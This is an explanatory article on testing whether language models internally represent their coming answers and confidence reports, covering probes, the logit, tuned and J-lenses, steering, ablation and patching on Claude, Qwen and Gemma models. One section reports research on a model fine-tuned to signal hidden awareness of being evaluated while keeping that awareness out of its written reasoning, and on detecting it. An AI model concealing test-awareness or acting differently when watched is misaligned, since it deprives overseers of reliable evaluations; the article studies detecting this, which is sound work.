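# Testing whether a language model represents the answer it is about to give, and whether that answer is right

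## What the two claims are and why neither implies the other

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. People use these models to answer questions, and also ask them how sure they are, whether they can do a task, or whether they noticed anything odd. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) points out that for many widely used models, such replies are the only measure of confidence available to outsiders, who cannot see the model's internal probabilities. Anyone who wants to rely on these replies has two questions to answer. The first is whether the model has an internal state that represents the coming reply, so that changing the state changes the reply. The second is whether the reply varies with the facts it is about. Each question needs different experiments, and a model can pass either test while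 failing the other.

### From text to a verbal report

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network updates the vector at each position (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). If the input is "New Orleans is in", attention moves information from "New" and "Orleans" to the position of "in", and a good model then gives "Louisiana" a high probability as the next token.

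Each position has a vector, called its residual stream, that passes from layer to layer. Every layer reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

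A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it runs. A direction is a fixed vector v in the same space as the residual stream h, and the inner product v·h measures how far h extends along it. Much of the field assumes that a concept such as "French" or "certain" corresponds to a direction or a small set of them, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. A probe is a simple classifier built on activations. To make one, a researcher records the activations for many prompts, labels each prompt with some property, and fits a rule that predicts the label from the activations. A probe that works on new prompts shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

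Testing whether a model uses a representation requires an intervention, which is a change to the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv. Ablation removes a component, such as the part of h that lies along v or the whole output of a layer. Patching replaces activations in one run with activations from another.

If someone asks a model for the capital of France and it says "Paris", that is its task answer, which can be right or wrong. If they then ask how sure it is, its reply, perhaps "almost certain", is a verbal report. Experimenters often collect the report in a separate run. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, gives the model the question, the answer options and its own earlier choice, and has it rate how likely that choice is to be correct. Reports fall into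 answer classes, such as yes and no, the ten labelled confidence levels that Kumaran used, or different sports if the model was told to think of a sport. The outcome is the fact against which the experimenter scores the report, such as whether Paris was right when the model reports "almost certain", or whether there was anything to notice when it reports "I notice nothing".

### The representation claim

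Write x for the prompt, R for the report and Z for a variable computed from the activations, such as the value of v·h at one layer and one position. Let an arrow mark a value that the experimenter forces on Z while the rest of the network runs as usual. The representation claim is that

P(R = r | x, Z ← z) ≠ P(R = r | x, Z ← z′)

for two values z and z′ that Z also takes in ordinary runs, with two conditions. The change has to be selective: the report moves from "sure" to "unsure" while the task answer, the grammar and the replies to unrelated questions stay as they were. It also has to hold across contexts, so that the same Z with the same two values works on questions and wordings that played no part in finding it.

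Without those conditions the claim is nearly trivial, because some computation produces every report, so every report has an internal cause. The prediction of the next token depends only on the last layer's vector at the last position. Copying that entire vector from a run about to output "sure" into a run about to output "unsure" will therefore change the report every time, in any transformer, even one with no confidence estimate. The claim is interesting when the cause can be separated from everything else in the vector and used again elsewhere.

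*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives this worry a mathematical form. It studies causal abstraction, a method that compares a network with a small hypothetical program. Here the program might compute a variable with the values "sure" and "unsure", then print it. The researcher picks an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to the program's variable. The researcher then overwrites these coordinates, maps back to activations with φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how often the network's output matches what the program would have printed after the same change.

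Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ may be any invertible function, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm. The assumptions are weak, roughly that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can still produce every output. Their experiments support this result. With flexible maps, they reached 100% accuracy in language models with random, untrained weights on a task called indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". They could also align the task's algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. However, as training went on, a simpler map sufficed. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on both the map's simplicity and its score. A representation test should fix the form of Z (one direction at one layer, for example) before scoring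 starts, and any test that uses a flexible map should include an untrained network as a control.

An experiment on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives an example of a separable and reusable representation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives each vocabulary token a direction in activation space based on the average effect of activations on later output. While the model processed a Spanish passage, they swapped the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked for the language of the passage, "Bonjour" when asked for the word for hello, and "Franc" when asked for the currency before the euro. When asked only to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The same edit changed several different answers but not the language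 of the continuation, which is hard to explain if it only made the model more likely to output one word.

Many candidates also fail at reuse, which Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity and list among four requirements for a belief-like representation. They describe how earlier probes for truth, trained on sentences like "Penguins can fly", had looked impressive. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. A direction found by such a probe could well fail to control the model's reports, and we would learn little from that failure about whether a better direction exists.

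### What a failed intervention leaves open

A successful edit supports the representation claim, but an edit that changes nothing is much weaker evidence against it, because it rules out only the combination of variable, layer, position and strength that the experimenter tried.

Networks can also compensate for damage. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single attention layers and found that another layer made up for part of the lost effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off units at random during training and could have explained the compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same when they ablated individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The effect appeared on ordinary training text as well as on factual prompts, but it was partial,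 noisy and varied from head to head.

Removing a component can change a model's output by less than the component contributed. GPT-2 Small, for example, contains a head that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If an experimenter removes an upstream component that promoted the token, the head has less to suppress, and the prediction recovers some of its strength. An observer who looks only at the output will therefore underrate the component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that the usual ways of ablating, which set a component to zero, to its average or to its value on another input, each amount to a single dose whose size depends on the data, so a null result at one dose is weak evidence about the others.

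A null result can also occur without compensation. The variable may be present in several places, so that editing one copy leaves the others intact. It may have a non-linear form that no single direction captures. The result of Sutter and colleagues is a reason to allow only simple maps in the test, but that restriction can also make the test miss such a variable. Or the edit may change the wrong part of a vector that does encode the concept. Gurnee and colleagues split their concept vectors into a part built from a few J-lens directions and a remainder, which held about 93% of the variance. Swapping one concept's remainder for another's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely outputs on only 5% of trials, compared with 88% for swaps along pure J-lens directions. A team that tested only the remainder would have found almost no effect, even though its large share of the variance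 made it a plausible candidate.

A negative representation test shows only that the variable tested does not control the report at the places and strengths tried. The result is more persuasive if the same procedure succeeds on a report whose internal cause the experimenter already knows.

### The tracking claim

Let Y be 1 if the task answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The tracking claim is that

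P(Y = 1 | R = r) ≠ P(Y = 1 | R = r′)

for at least two answer classes r and r′. In words, the share of right answers differs with the report. Where the report concerns a state of the model, Y is whether the state was present. Nobody has to open up the network to test this. A list of reports and a list of outcomes will do, provided that the scoring of the outcomes did not depend on the reports.

The claim doesn't specify how the match comes about. A model might estimate the quality of its own recall. Another might have learned that questions about obscure medieval bishops tend to be answered incorrectly, and give "unsure" when it recognizes one from the wording. Both models would satisfy the claim, but only the first monitors itself in any interesting sense.

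The tracking claim is about a model's reports, while a related but distinct claim is about its activations. A probe may predict from the residual stream whether an answer is right even when the verbal report does not reflect that information. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement concerns what a decoder reads from the model's internal states. They also require that the model use the representation to produce its output, and they would speak of belief only if both requirements are met. Their comparison with earlier criteria by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding shows why accuracy and use are distinct. On Harding's account, an internal pattern counts as a representation only if it could misrepresent. If that is right, a representation of "this answer is correct" must be able to be present and affect the output when the answer is wrong.

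### One hundred questions

In an invented example, two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Each reports "sure" for 50 answers and "unsure" for the other 50.

| Report | Model A: right | Model A: wrong | Model B: right | Model B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sure" | 30 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| "unsure" | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |

In model A, the experimenters have a direction whose value separates "sure" runs from "unsure" runs. When they set it to the opposite value, 95 of the 100 reports flip and the task answers stay the same. In model B, they build a candidate variable the same way and set it to the opposite value, but no report changes.

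Model A's reports are worthless as a guide to its answers, since 60% are right after "sure" and 60% after "unsure". In model B the shares are 90% and 30%. Two standard scores express the difference. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence report than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Each model has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In model A the right answer has the higher report in 30 × 20 = 600 pairs, and 1,200 pairs are ties:

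AUROC(A) = (600 + ½ × 1,200) / 2,400 = 0.50

which is what coin flips would score. In model B the right answer has the higher report in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs. The ties number 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750, so

AUROC(B) = (1,575 + ½ × 750) / 2,400 ≈ 0.81.

The expected calibration error, ECE, needs a number for each word. Read "sure" as 90% and "unsure" as 30%. ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, weighted by how many answers fall into each class:

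ECE(A) = ½ × |0.90 − 0.60| + ½ × |0.30 − 0.60| = 0.30

ECE(B) = ½ × |0.90 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.30 − 0.30| = 0

ECE and AUROC measure different things. Reading model B's words as 100% and 80% instead raises its ECE to 0.30, as bad as model A's, but leaves its AUROC at 0.81, because AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. Reading both of model A's words as 60% lowers its ECE to 0, but its reports remain useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. With two answer classes, the tracking claim means that AUROC differs from 0.50. A value below 0.50 also counts, and would mean that the model says "sure" more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

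A sample of 100 questions is too small to rule out a modest amount of tracking in model A, even though its shares are equal. With 50 answers in each class, a 95% interval around the difference of zero extends about 19 percentage points either way. The 60-point difference in model B is far outside that margin.

The two sets of results don't contradict each other. The representation test compares reports on the same prompt under two settings of Z and doesn't consider whether the task answer was right, so Model A's variable might be a habit of assertive phrasing that depends on the tone of the question. The tracking test compares different questions without changing the activations, so Model B may compute its reports from a variable that nobody has tried yet, or from several redundant ones.

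A third model shows this independence more clearly. It has the same counts as model B, and a variable that experimenters can flip to reverse its reports without changing its task answers. If they flip it on all 100 questions, 15 of the 50 answers marked "sure" are right, and AUROC drops from 0.81 to 0.19. The experimenters have complete control over the reports, but using it has made good reports misleading.

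| | Reports vary with the outcome | Reports do not vary with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Editing Z changes the report, selectively and across contexts** | The experimenters can control the report, and it carries information about the outcome. Whether that information travels through Z is still open. | Model A. The report has a separable internal cause, and a user learns nothing about the outcome from it. |
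| **No edit tried so far changes the report** | Model B. A user can learn from the report, and its cause is unknown. | No support for either claim. The report may be a fixed habit, or the experimenters may have picked the wrong variable and too few questions. |

A model can be in the cell with both positive results even if Z isn't what makes its reports track correctness. The reports could depend on both Z and a second variable, with Z nearly constant in ordinary use and the second variable accounting for all the tracking. Editing Z would still flip the reports. Real models seldom fit neatly into one cell. Kumaran measured AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68 for the verbal confidence of four models against the correctness of their answers. These values are mostly closer to model A than to model B.

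### The precedent in the study of consciousness

Neuroscientists drew a similar distinction before anyone applied it to language models. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) argue in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* that the word "consciousness" covers two kinds of information processing. In the first, C1 or global availability, the brain selects a piece of information that memory, planning and speech can then all use. A car lacks C1, in their example, because its fuel light comes on but nothing else in the machine responds, and the car drives past the petrol stations. In the second, C2 or self-monitoring, a system gets information about its own processing, such as a sense of how likely a decision is to be right.

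"What is consciousness, and could machines have it?" describes C1 and C2 as orthogonal, although both depend on the prefrontal cortex in humans, and gives examples of each without the other. A false memory is C1 without C2, because the content comes to mind and the person can report it but has no accurate estimate of its reliability. Typists show C2 without C1 when they slow down after a mistake they have not consciously noticed. Inactivating parts of the prefrontal cortex can also impair judgements about one's own performance without impairing the performance itself.

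Only one of the two human examples closely matches the claims about models. A false memory resembles model A, where something affects the report without being a guide to the truth. The slowing typist differs from model B because the typist has an accurate internal signal that never reaches a report, while model B's reports are accurate and their cause is unknown. The nearest equivalent in a language model would be a case where a probe detects errors that the model's own statements don't mention. C2 also requires more than tracking, since a model can track by relying on the wording of the question, without monitoring itself.

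Dehaene returned to the distinction with the neurologist Lionel Naccache after Gurnee and colleagues' work on the J-lens at Anthropic. Anthropic invited their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), and published it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache judge that the model meets the C1 criterion. Their evidence is that the contents of the J-space, the set of activations that sparse non-negative sums of J-lens vectors can express, are available for report, and that the model also uses them in reasoning that has no immediate output. The first finding is expected, because Gurnee and colleagues built the lens to find reportable content. In 2017, Dehaene and colleagues had held that machines of the time mostly did the kind of processing that is unconscious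 in humans.

Dehaene and Naccache are much more reserved about C2 in their commentary. They see "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring, including J-space contents about the model's own honesty and about being tested. They find it striking that the base model, before it is trained to be an assistant, already has a workspace but does not seem to monitor itself, which would be C1 without C2 in a machine. To settle the matter, they propose testing whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its errors, and the boundary between what it knows and what it does not. Gurnee and colleagues have since reported a first result of this kind, in which the token "damn" appeared in the J-space after the model failed to suppress a thought as instructed. The token tracks failure only if it appears less often after successes, and the commentary does not give that comparison.

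## Reading a coming answer from the model's activations

To test for a representation, researchers first look for a candidate variable Z, a quantity that differs between answer classes. They can fit Z to labelled runs, which gives a probe, or derive it from how the model turns its activations into words. Several tools called lenses take the second approach, translating an activation from the middle of the network into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens.

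### Four ways to find a candidate

The simplest probe for a yes-or-no report uses a direction v, which is the average activation before "yes" replies minus the average before "no" replies. It scores a new activation h as v·h. This method assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in the reply. If the "yes" runs have shorter questions, v will partly encode length, the same kind of error as in the truth probes that Herrmann and Levinstein tested. However, researchers can train a probe for any property they can label, including one that the vocabulary has no word for.

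The logit lens needs no labels. It applies the model's last two steps, a normalization that rescales the vector and the unembedding matrix W_U, directly to a middle layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

The result is the set of token scores the model would produce if the layers after ℓ added nothing. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last layer. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the network, where few updates remain, but less so towards the beginning, where the readings often make no sense.

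The tuned lens corrects for the change of coordinates by training a separate linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's activation. If a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to get from "spider" to "8", but the training favors a map that shows "8" early over one that shows "spider". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way when a prompt involves an unstated intermediate step. They consider it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting internal computation.

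The J-lens also uses one linear map per layer, but researchers compute the map from the effect of activations on later output instead of training it to predict that output. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, compares it with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, and then words such as "legs" and "claws" rank first. This is a single prompt, but the result fits what Gurnee and colleagues report for Claude, where the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and the J-lens gives readable results in earlier layers. They add that the logit lens captures much of the same structure somewhat less reliably, so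 it makes a good low-compute baseline.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Labelled runs | The classes differ only in the labelled property | Any decodable difference between the classes, including accidental ones |
| Logit lens | Only the model | Middle layers share the last layer's coordinates | Words close to the output, mostly in late layers |
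| Tuned lens | Unlabelled text and a training run | The best translation is the one that best predicts the output | The coming output, often ahead of the steps that lead to it |
| J-lens | Unlabelled text and one round of gradient computation | Average linear effects describe what an activation can make the model say | Single words that the model could go on to say, from the middle layers onwards |

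### Deriving the J-lens

Take the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, a vector h_ℓ,t of d numbers, and add a tiny vector δ to it. The remaining layers transform this change, and attention can carry it to later positions. It therefore alters the final-layer vector at t and at every later position t′. For a small enough δ the relation is linear:

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

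The expression in brackets is the Jacobian, a d × d matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final vector changes with respect to the j-th number of the earlier one. Software computes the matrix by backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training. Ignoring normalization, multiplying a change in the final vector by W_U gives the change in every token's score.

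A Jacobian from one prompt describes that prompt only. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over source positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

J_ℓ = E over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts [∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

This gives one matrix per layer, which the researcher computes once and can reuse on any prompt. Reading an activation means multiplying it by J_ℓ and then applying the model's ordinary last steps:

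lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, and sorting the tokens by probability gives the ranked list. When J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this method is the same as the logit lens.

Averaging the Jacobian across contexts separates what the model could say from what it is saying in one particular context, because it lowers the scores of words that the activation promotes only because of the current question. Suppose a researcher pushes the activation along a direction for "French" in four prompts, and the push raises the score of "French" by 2 in all four. In one prompt, which asks for a capital, the push also raises "Paris" by 4, but it has no effect on "Paris" in the other three. A Jacobian from the capital prompt alone would rank "Paris" (4) above "French" (2), whereas the average over all four ranks "French" (2) above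 "Paris" (1). Counting effects on later positions adds words that the model might use further on, although Gurnee and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they counted only effects on the current position.

The row of W_U J_ℓ that belongs to a token w is that token's J-lens vector, v_w. Apart from normalization, the token's score is v_w·h_ℓ, so each vector can serve as a ready-made probe for one word. For a yes-or-no report, a natural candidate is

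Z = (v_yes − v_no)·h_ℓ

This Z was not fitted to the reports, so it does not reflect accidental differences between the "yes" and "no" runs of a training set. The experimenter can also fix its simple form in advance, which guards against the problem Sutter and colleagues found with flexible maps.

### The J-space and its limit of about 25 vectors

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors may span the entire space. In that case every activation, even a random one, is a weighted sum of J-lens vectors, and there are infinitely many ways to write the sum. Gurnee and colleagues get a meaningful set by limiting the sum. They define the J-space as all vectors of the form

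a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

where the v's can be any k of the J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace in the sense of linear algebra. Adding two of its members can produce a vector that needs up to 50 J-lens vectors and so falls outside. Geometrically it is a union of cones, one for each choice of k tokens. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, which an algorithm called gradient pursuit finds approximately.

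The figure of 25 comes from *J-Space*, where the researchers added J-lens vectors to the reconstruction of an activation until the next one improved it less than a random direction of the same size. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors levelled off at around 25, and together they accounted for no more than about a tenth of the activation's variance. Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary and vary it between experiments. For example, they use 16 when they split concept vectors into two parts. A result that depends on the split should therefore hold at several values of k.

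The decomposition also gives a second way to read the activations. J-lens vectors overlap, so a list of the highest scores can contain several forms of the same word. Adding a vector that points almost the same way as one already included improves a sparse sum little, so the decomposition usually gives a less repetitive list of concepts.

### Choosing the layer, the position and the prompt

J-lens readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. In the final layers the reading switched to "edly", the rest of the word. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying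 the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, before the reading again switched to the text being copied.

The last layers are also misleading for someone studying a coming report. A reading there predicts the reply very well because it is almost the output itself, so success in the middle layers is more informative. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used the range from 38% to 92% of the model's depth, taken from the Claude results before they looked at their own labels.

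A relevant reading may occur much earlier than the token just before the reply, which is the obvious place to look. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then wrote the start of its reply, in which it claimed to have detected one. The most likely next word was "elephant". That word was already among the top J-lens readings at the comma after "If so" in the user's message.

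The question in the prompt also affects what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passage with two different questions. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. When they asked for the next word itself, those words appeared nowhere, yet the model answered with an adjective, "unacceptable". It had used the information without making the label available to report. Researchers looking for a report variable should therefore record runs in which the model is asked for the report, and should not conclude from a missing word that the model lacks the information.

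Words in the prompt can also confound this reading. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can make it appear in the lens almost as strongly as instructing the model to focus on it. Prompts that ask for confidence often list the permitted replies, so "certain" may appear in the lens regardless of what the model is about to say. The test therefore needs to compare runs with the same list but different replies.

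### Reading the sport a model is about to name

To check the J-lens on a simple report, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, a country or an animal, and then name it in one word. They applied the lens at the colon just before the name. In the sport example, "Soccer" stood out at a late layer, the last they count as part of the workspace, and the model then said "Soccer".

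They repeated this for 14 categories. In each, they ranked 10 candidate answers by J-lens score and again by the score the model gave each candidate as its next token. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was typically high and increased towards the end of the workspace.

This confirms that the lens can read a coming report, but the finding is modest. The lens is derived from effects on output, so some agreement was likely from the start, and at the colon the word the model could say is also the word it is about to say. The result also doesn't show when the model chose soccer. It may have done so when it read the instruction or only at the colon, and readings from the colon alone can't distinguish the two.

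### Looking for awareness of a test

A state that the model doesn't put into words is harder to read. To score the reading, an experimenter has to know whether the state was present on each prompt. Donnelly and colleagues built a model to provide that label. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer when they believe they are under evaluation. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the model's written reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

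On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers by default and in 94.3% when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation. When the prompt denied this, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in the comparison. The label is still narrower than "awareness of a test", because the sign correlated with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test item (rank correlation 0.42) but not with its remarks that the user was trying to test it (−0.09).

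Donnelly and colleagues then measured how much probability a J-lens fitted on the original model gave to groups of words about evaluation, deployment, or neither. They combined the groups in different ways to get 22 scores, which they computed at 11 positions between the user's message and the answer. They used AUROC to measure how well each one predicted the section sign.

The best results came from the position just before the model began to reason. A long list of words such as "test", "exam" and "benchmark", set against words such as "user", "customer" and "production", reached a median AUROC of 0.717 over four datasets, with individual values from 0.516 to 0.821. A list with only two target words, "fictional" and "simulation", taken from Gurnee and colleagues' work, reached 0.531 on the same activations, so the choice of words alone determined whether the result was moderate or close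 to chance. The 0.717 is probably too high, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of the 22 scores using the same labels they used to evaluate it.

Other methods did no better. The best of ten probes had a median of 0.661 at that position. Directions unrelated to evaluation had a 95th percentile of 0.692 after the same layer selection, so selection alone could have produced the probe's score. Activation Oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation, reached 0.632.

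A readout can also look better than it is because of how the prompts are worded. In BBH, a reasoning benchmark, every prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The long word list scored 0.975 at that position, before the model had processed anything else in the user's message. A baseline that uses only the prompt text would reveal this problem.

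### Looking for signs that a model rejects a false fact

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in the prompt as its own knowledge. The trained model often acted on false statements that it had never seen in training. The researchers used the J-lens to test whether the model still represented these statements as false without saying so.

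They counted falsity words, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", among the ten highest J-lens readings at each layer from 16 to 28 of 36, and averaged the counts. The list had 15 English and 35 Chinese words because readings from Qwen mix the two languages. They took one set of readings at the end of the tag. At that point every model has read the same text, so differences in the models' replies cannot affect the count.

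| Model | False facts | True facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| After training with the tag | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The column for true facts shows that the original model doesn't show falsity words for every statement. Fine-tuning might have moved the representation to where the old lens could no longer read it, so Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens on each trained model. The gap between false and true facts stayed at 0.004 or less. They also put false statements in the system prompt without the tag. The count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones, so the training had also weakened the signal outside the tag.

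They also compared the count with behaviour. In conversations about 80 false facts, the user twice told the model that it was wrong. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. The model with the lower count of falsity words was therefore more likely to keep asserting the false facts. Within the trained model, the count didn't indicate which facts it would defend (a correlation of 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.26). After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, in the expected direction. A readout can clearly separate two models without predicting how either will behave on individual prompts, which a representation test requires.

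### What a readout can miss or overstate

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, but many reports take more than one. "Almost certain", for example, has no vector of its own, "almost" can begin many other phrases, and "certain" has a second meaning in "a certain man". Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. An experimenter can also ask for replies that fit in one token. Plain words such as "yes" and "no" are safer for this than a code such as "B" for "almost certain", because the vector for "B" reflects what makes the model say that letter in ordinary text, where it has nothing to do with confidence.

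When a single word isn't enough, the experimenter needs a word list. The two applications above suggest that the list should come from runs not used for scoring, cover every language that appears in the readings, and have a matched list of control words. Reporting results for more than one list shows how much they depend on the choice of list.

A clear reading doesn't show that the model uses what the lens displays. While Claude copied the sentence about the painting, "orange" ranked first in the readings, but no fruit appeared in the text. J-lens vectors are derived from causal effects averaged over other prompts, so the effect on a particular prompt may be zero. Z can also rise before every "yes" because a third variable causes both. Only an intervention on Z, such as swapping the "yes" and "no" components of the activation, can rule this out.

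## Changing the activations to change the answer

Suppose a user asks a model whether it is sure of the answer it has just given. To measure whether an edit to the activations changes the model's report, an experimenter can use M, the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" just before the reply. M is more informative than the printed word, because an edit can change M a lot without changing the reply.

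### Four kinds of intervention

In the table, h is an activation, v a direction and α a strength. A and B are two runs, and P selects the part of the activation to copy.

| Intervention | New activation | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv | The direction can move the report |
| Ablation | h − (v·h / v·v) v | The report needs the component along v |
| Corrupt-and-restore patching | The clean run's h, at one site in a corrupted run | One site is enough to recover the report |
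| Swap between runs | h_A + P(h_B − h_A) | The site carries the answer class and not the item's content, provided that only the report changes |

Steering is the easiest method to run. If M rises with α and falls when α is negative, steering along v can change the report. But if v·h hardly varies in ordinary runs, the model's usual reports don't depend on it.

Ablation sets v·h to zero. If the reports then no longer differ between "sure" and "unsure" cases, they depended on that component. Removing a direction the model uses to understand the question would also disturb the reports, so the experimenter has to check whether the same ablation changes the task answers and some unrelated replies.

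Corrupt-and-restore patching takes three runs. The clean run gives, say, M = 4. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds noise to the vectors for the key words of the question, and M drops to −2. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenter puts back the clean activation at one layer and one position. If M recovers to 2.5, the share recovered is

(M_restored − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75.

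Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the relevant information passes. The map doesn't show what that information is, since a site that restores the report may hold the whole question. The last layer at the last position trivially scores 1.

Copying activations between runs can test whether a site represents the class ("sure" or "unsure") separately from the content of the question. Run A asks about the capital of France and ends in "sure", while run B asks about a medieval bishop and ends in "unsure". The experimenter copies the activations at a site, or along one direction within it, from B into A. If the model now reports "unsure" but still answers "Paris" and takes the question to be about France, the copy transferred the class without the content. A third run, about another topic but also ending in "sure", serves as a control. Copying from that run into A should not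 change the report. If it does, either the site carries content or the copying itself disrupts the model.

Gurnee and colleagues used a related method to locate the steps of a calculation in Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt was "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires the intermediate values 21 and 42. To replace 21 with another value, they averaged the activations over many prompts where the intermediate had that value, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth. Replacing 42 worked at around 79%, and replacing the final value, 49, worked only in the last few layers. In the J-lens readout, each number had appeared at about the depth where replacing it changed the answer.

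### The coordinate swap by hand

The main intervention in the work on Claude needs no second run. It exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors within one activation, a source vector v_s for the concept that is present and a target vector v_t for the concept to put in its place. With V = [v_s v_t] as the matrix whose columns are the two vectors, the steps are

c = V†h, then h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

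V† is the pseudoinverse, which finds the two coordinates whose weighted sum comes closest to h. The function σ exchanges them.

Take v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). Only v_t has a second entry, so its coordinate must be 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. That accounts for 0.6 of the first entry of h and leaves 3 for v_s. The coordinates are therefore 3 and 1, and exchanging them gives

h′ = 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (2.8, 2.4, 5).

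The third entry stays at 5 because both vectors are zero there. The inner product v_s·h would have given 3.6 instead of 3, because v_s and v_t overlap and the inner product also includes part of the v_t component. The pseudoinverse avoids this double counting.

The swap leaves the activation's length at about 6.2 here, because both vectors have length 1. If neither concept is present, both coordinates are near zero and the swap changes almost nothing.

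### Replacing soccer with rugby

In the experiment where Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and then named it, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the model's activations at every token position. The model then reported that it had thought of rugby. Anthropic's plain-language account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the rival explanation, that these activations only record the answer, to a scoreboard, which can be changed without changing who wins. The edit's effect on the answer is evidence against that explanation.

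This swap along J-lens vectors succeeded 88% of the time across the 14 categories, with random targets from outside the model's ten most likely outputs. The result doesn't show whether any other representation of "rugby" would have worked as well.

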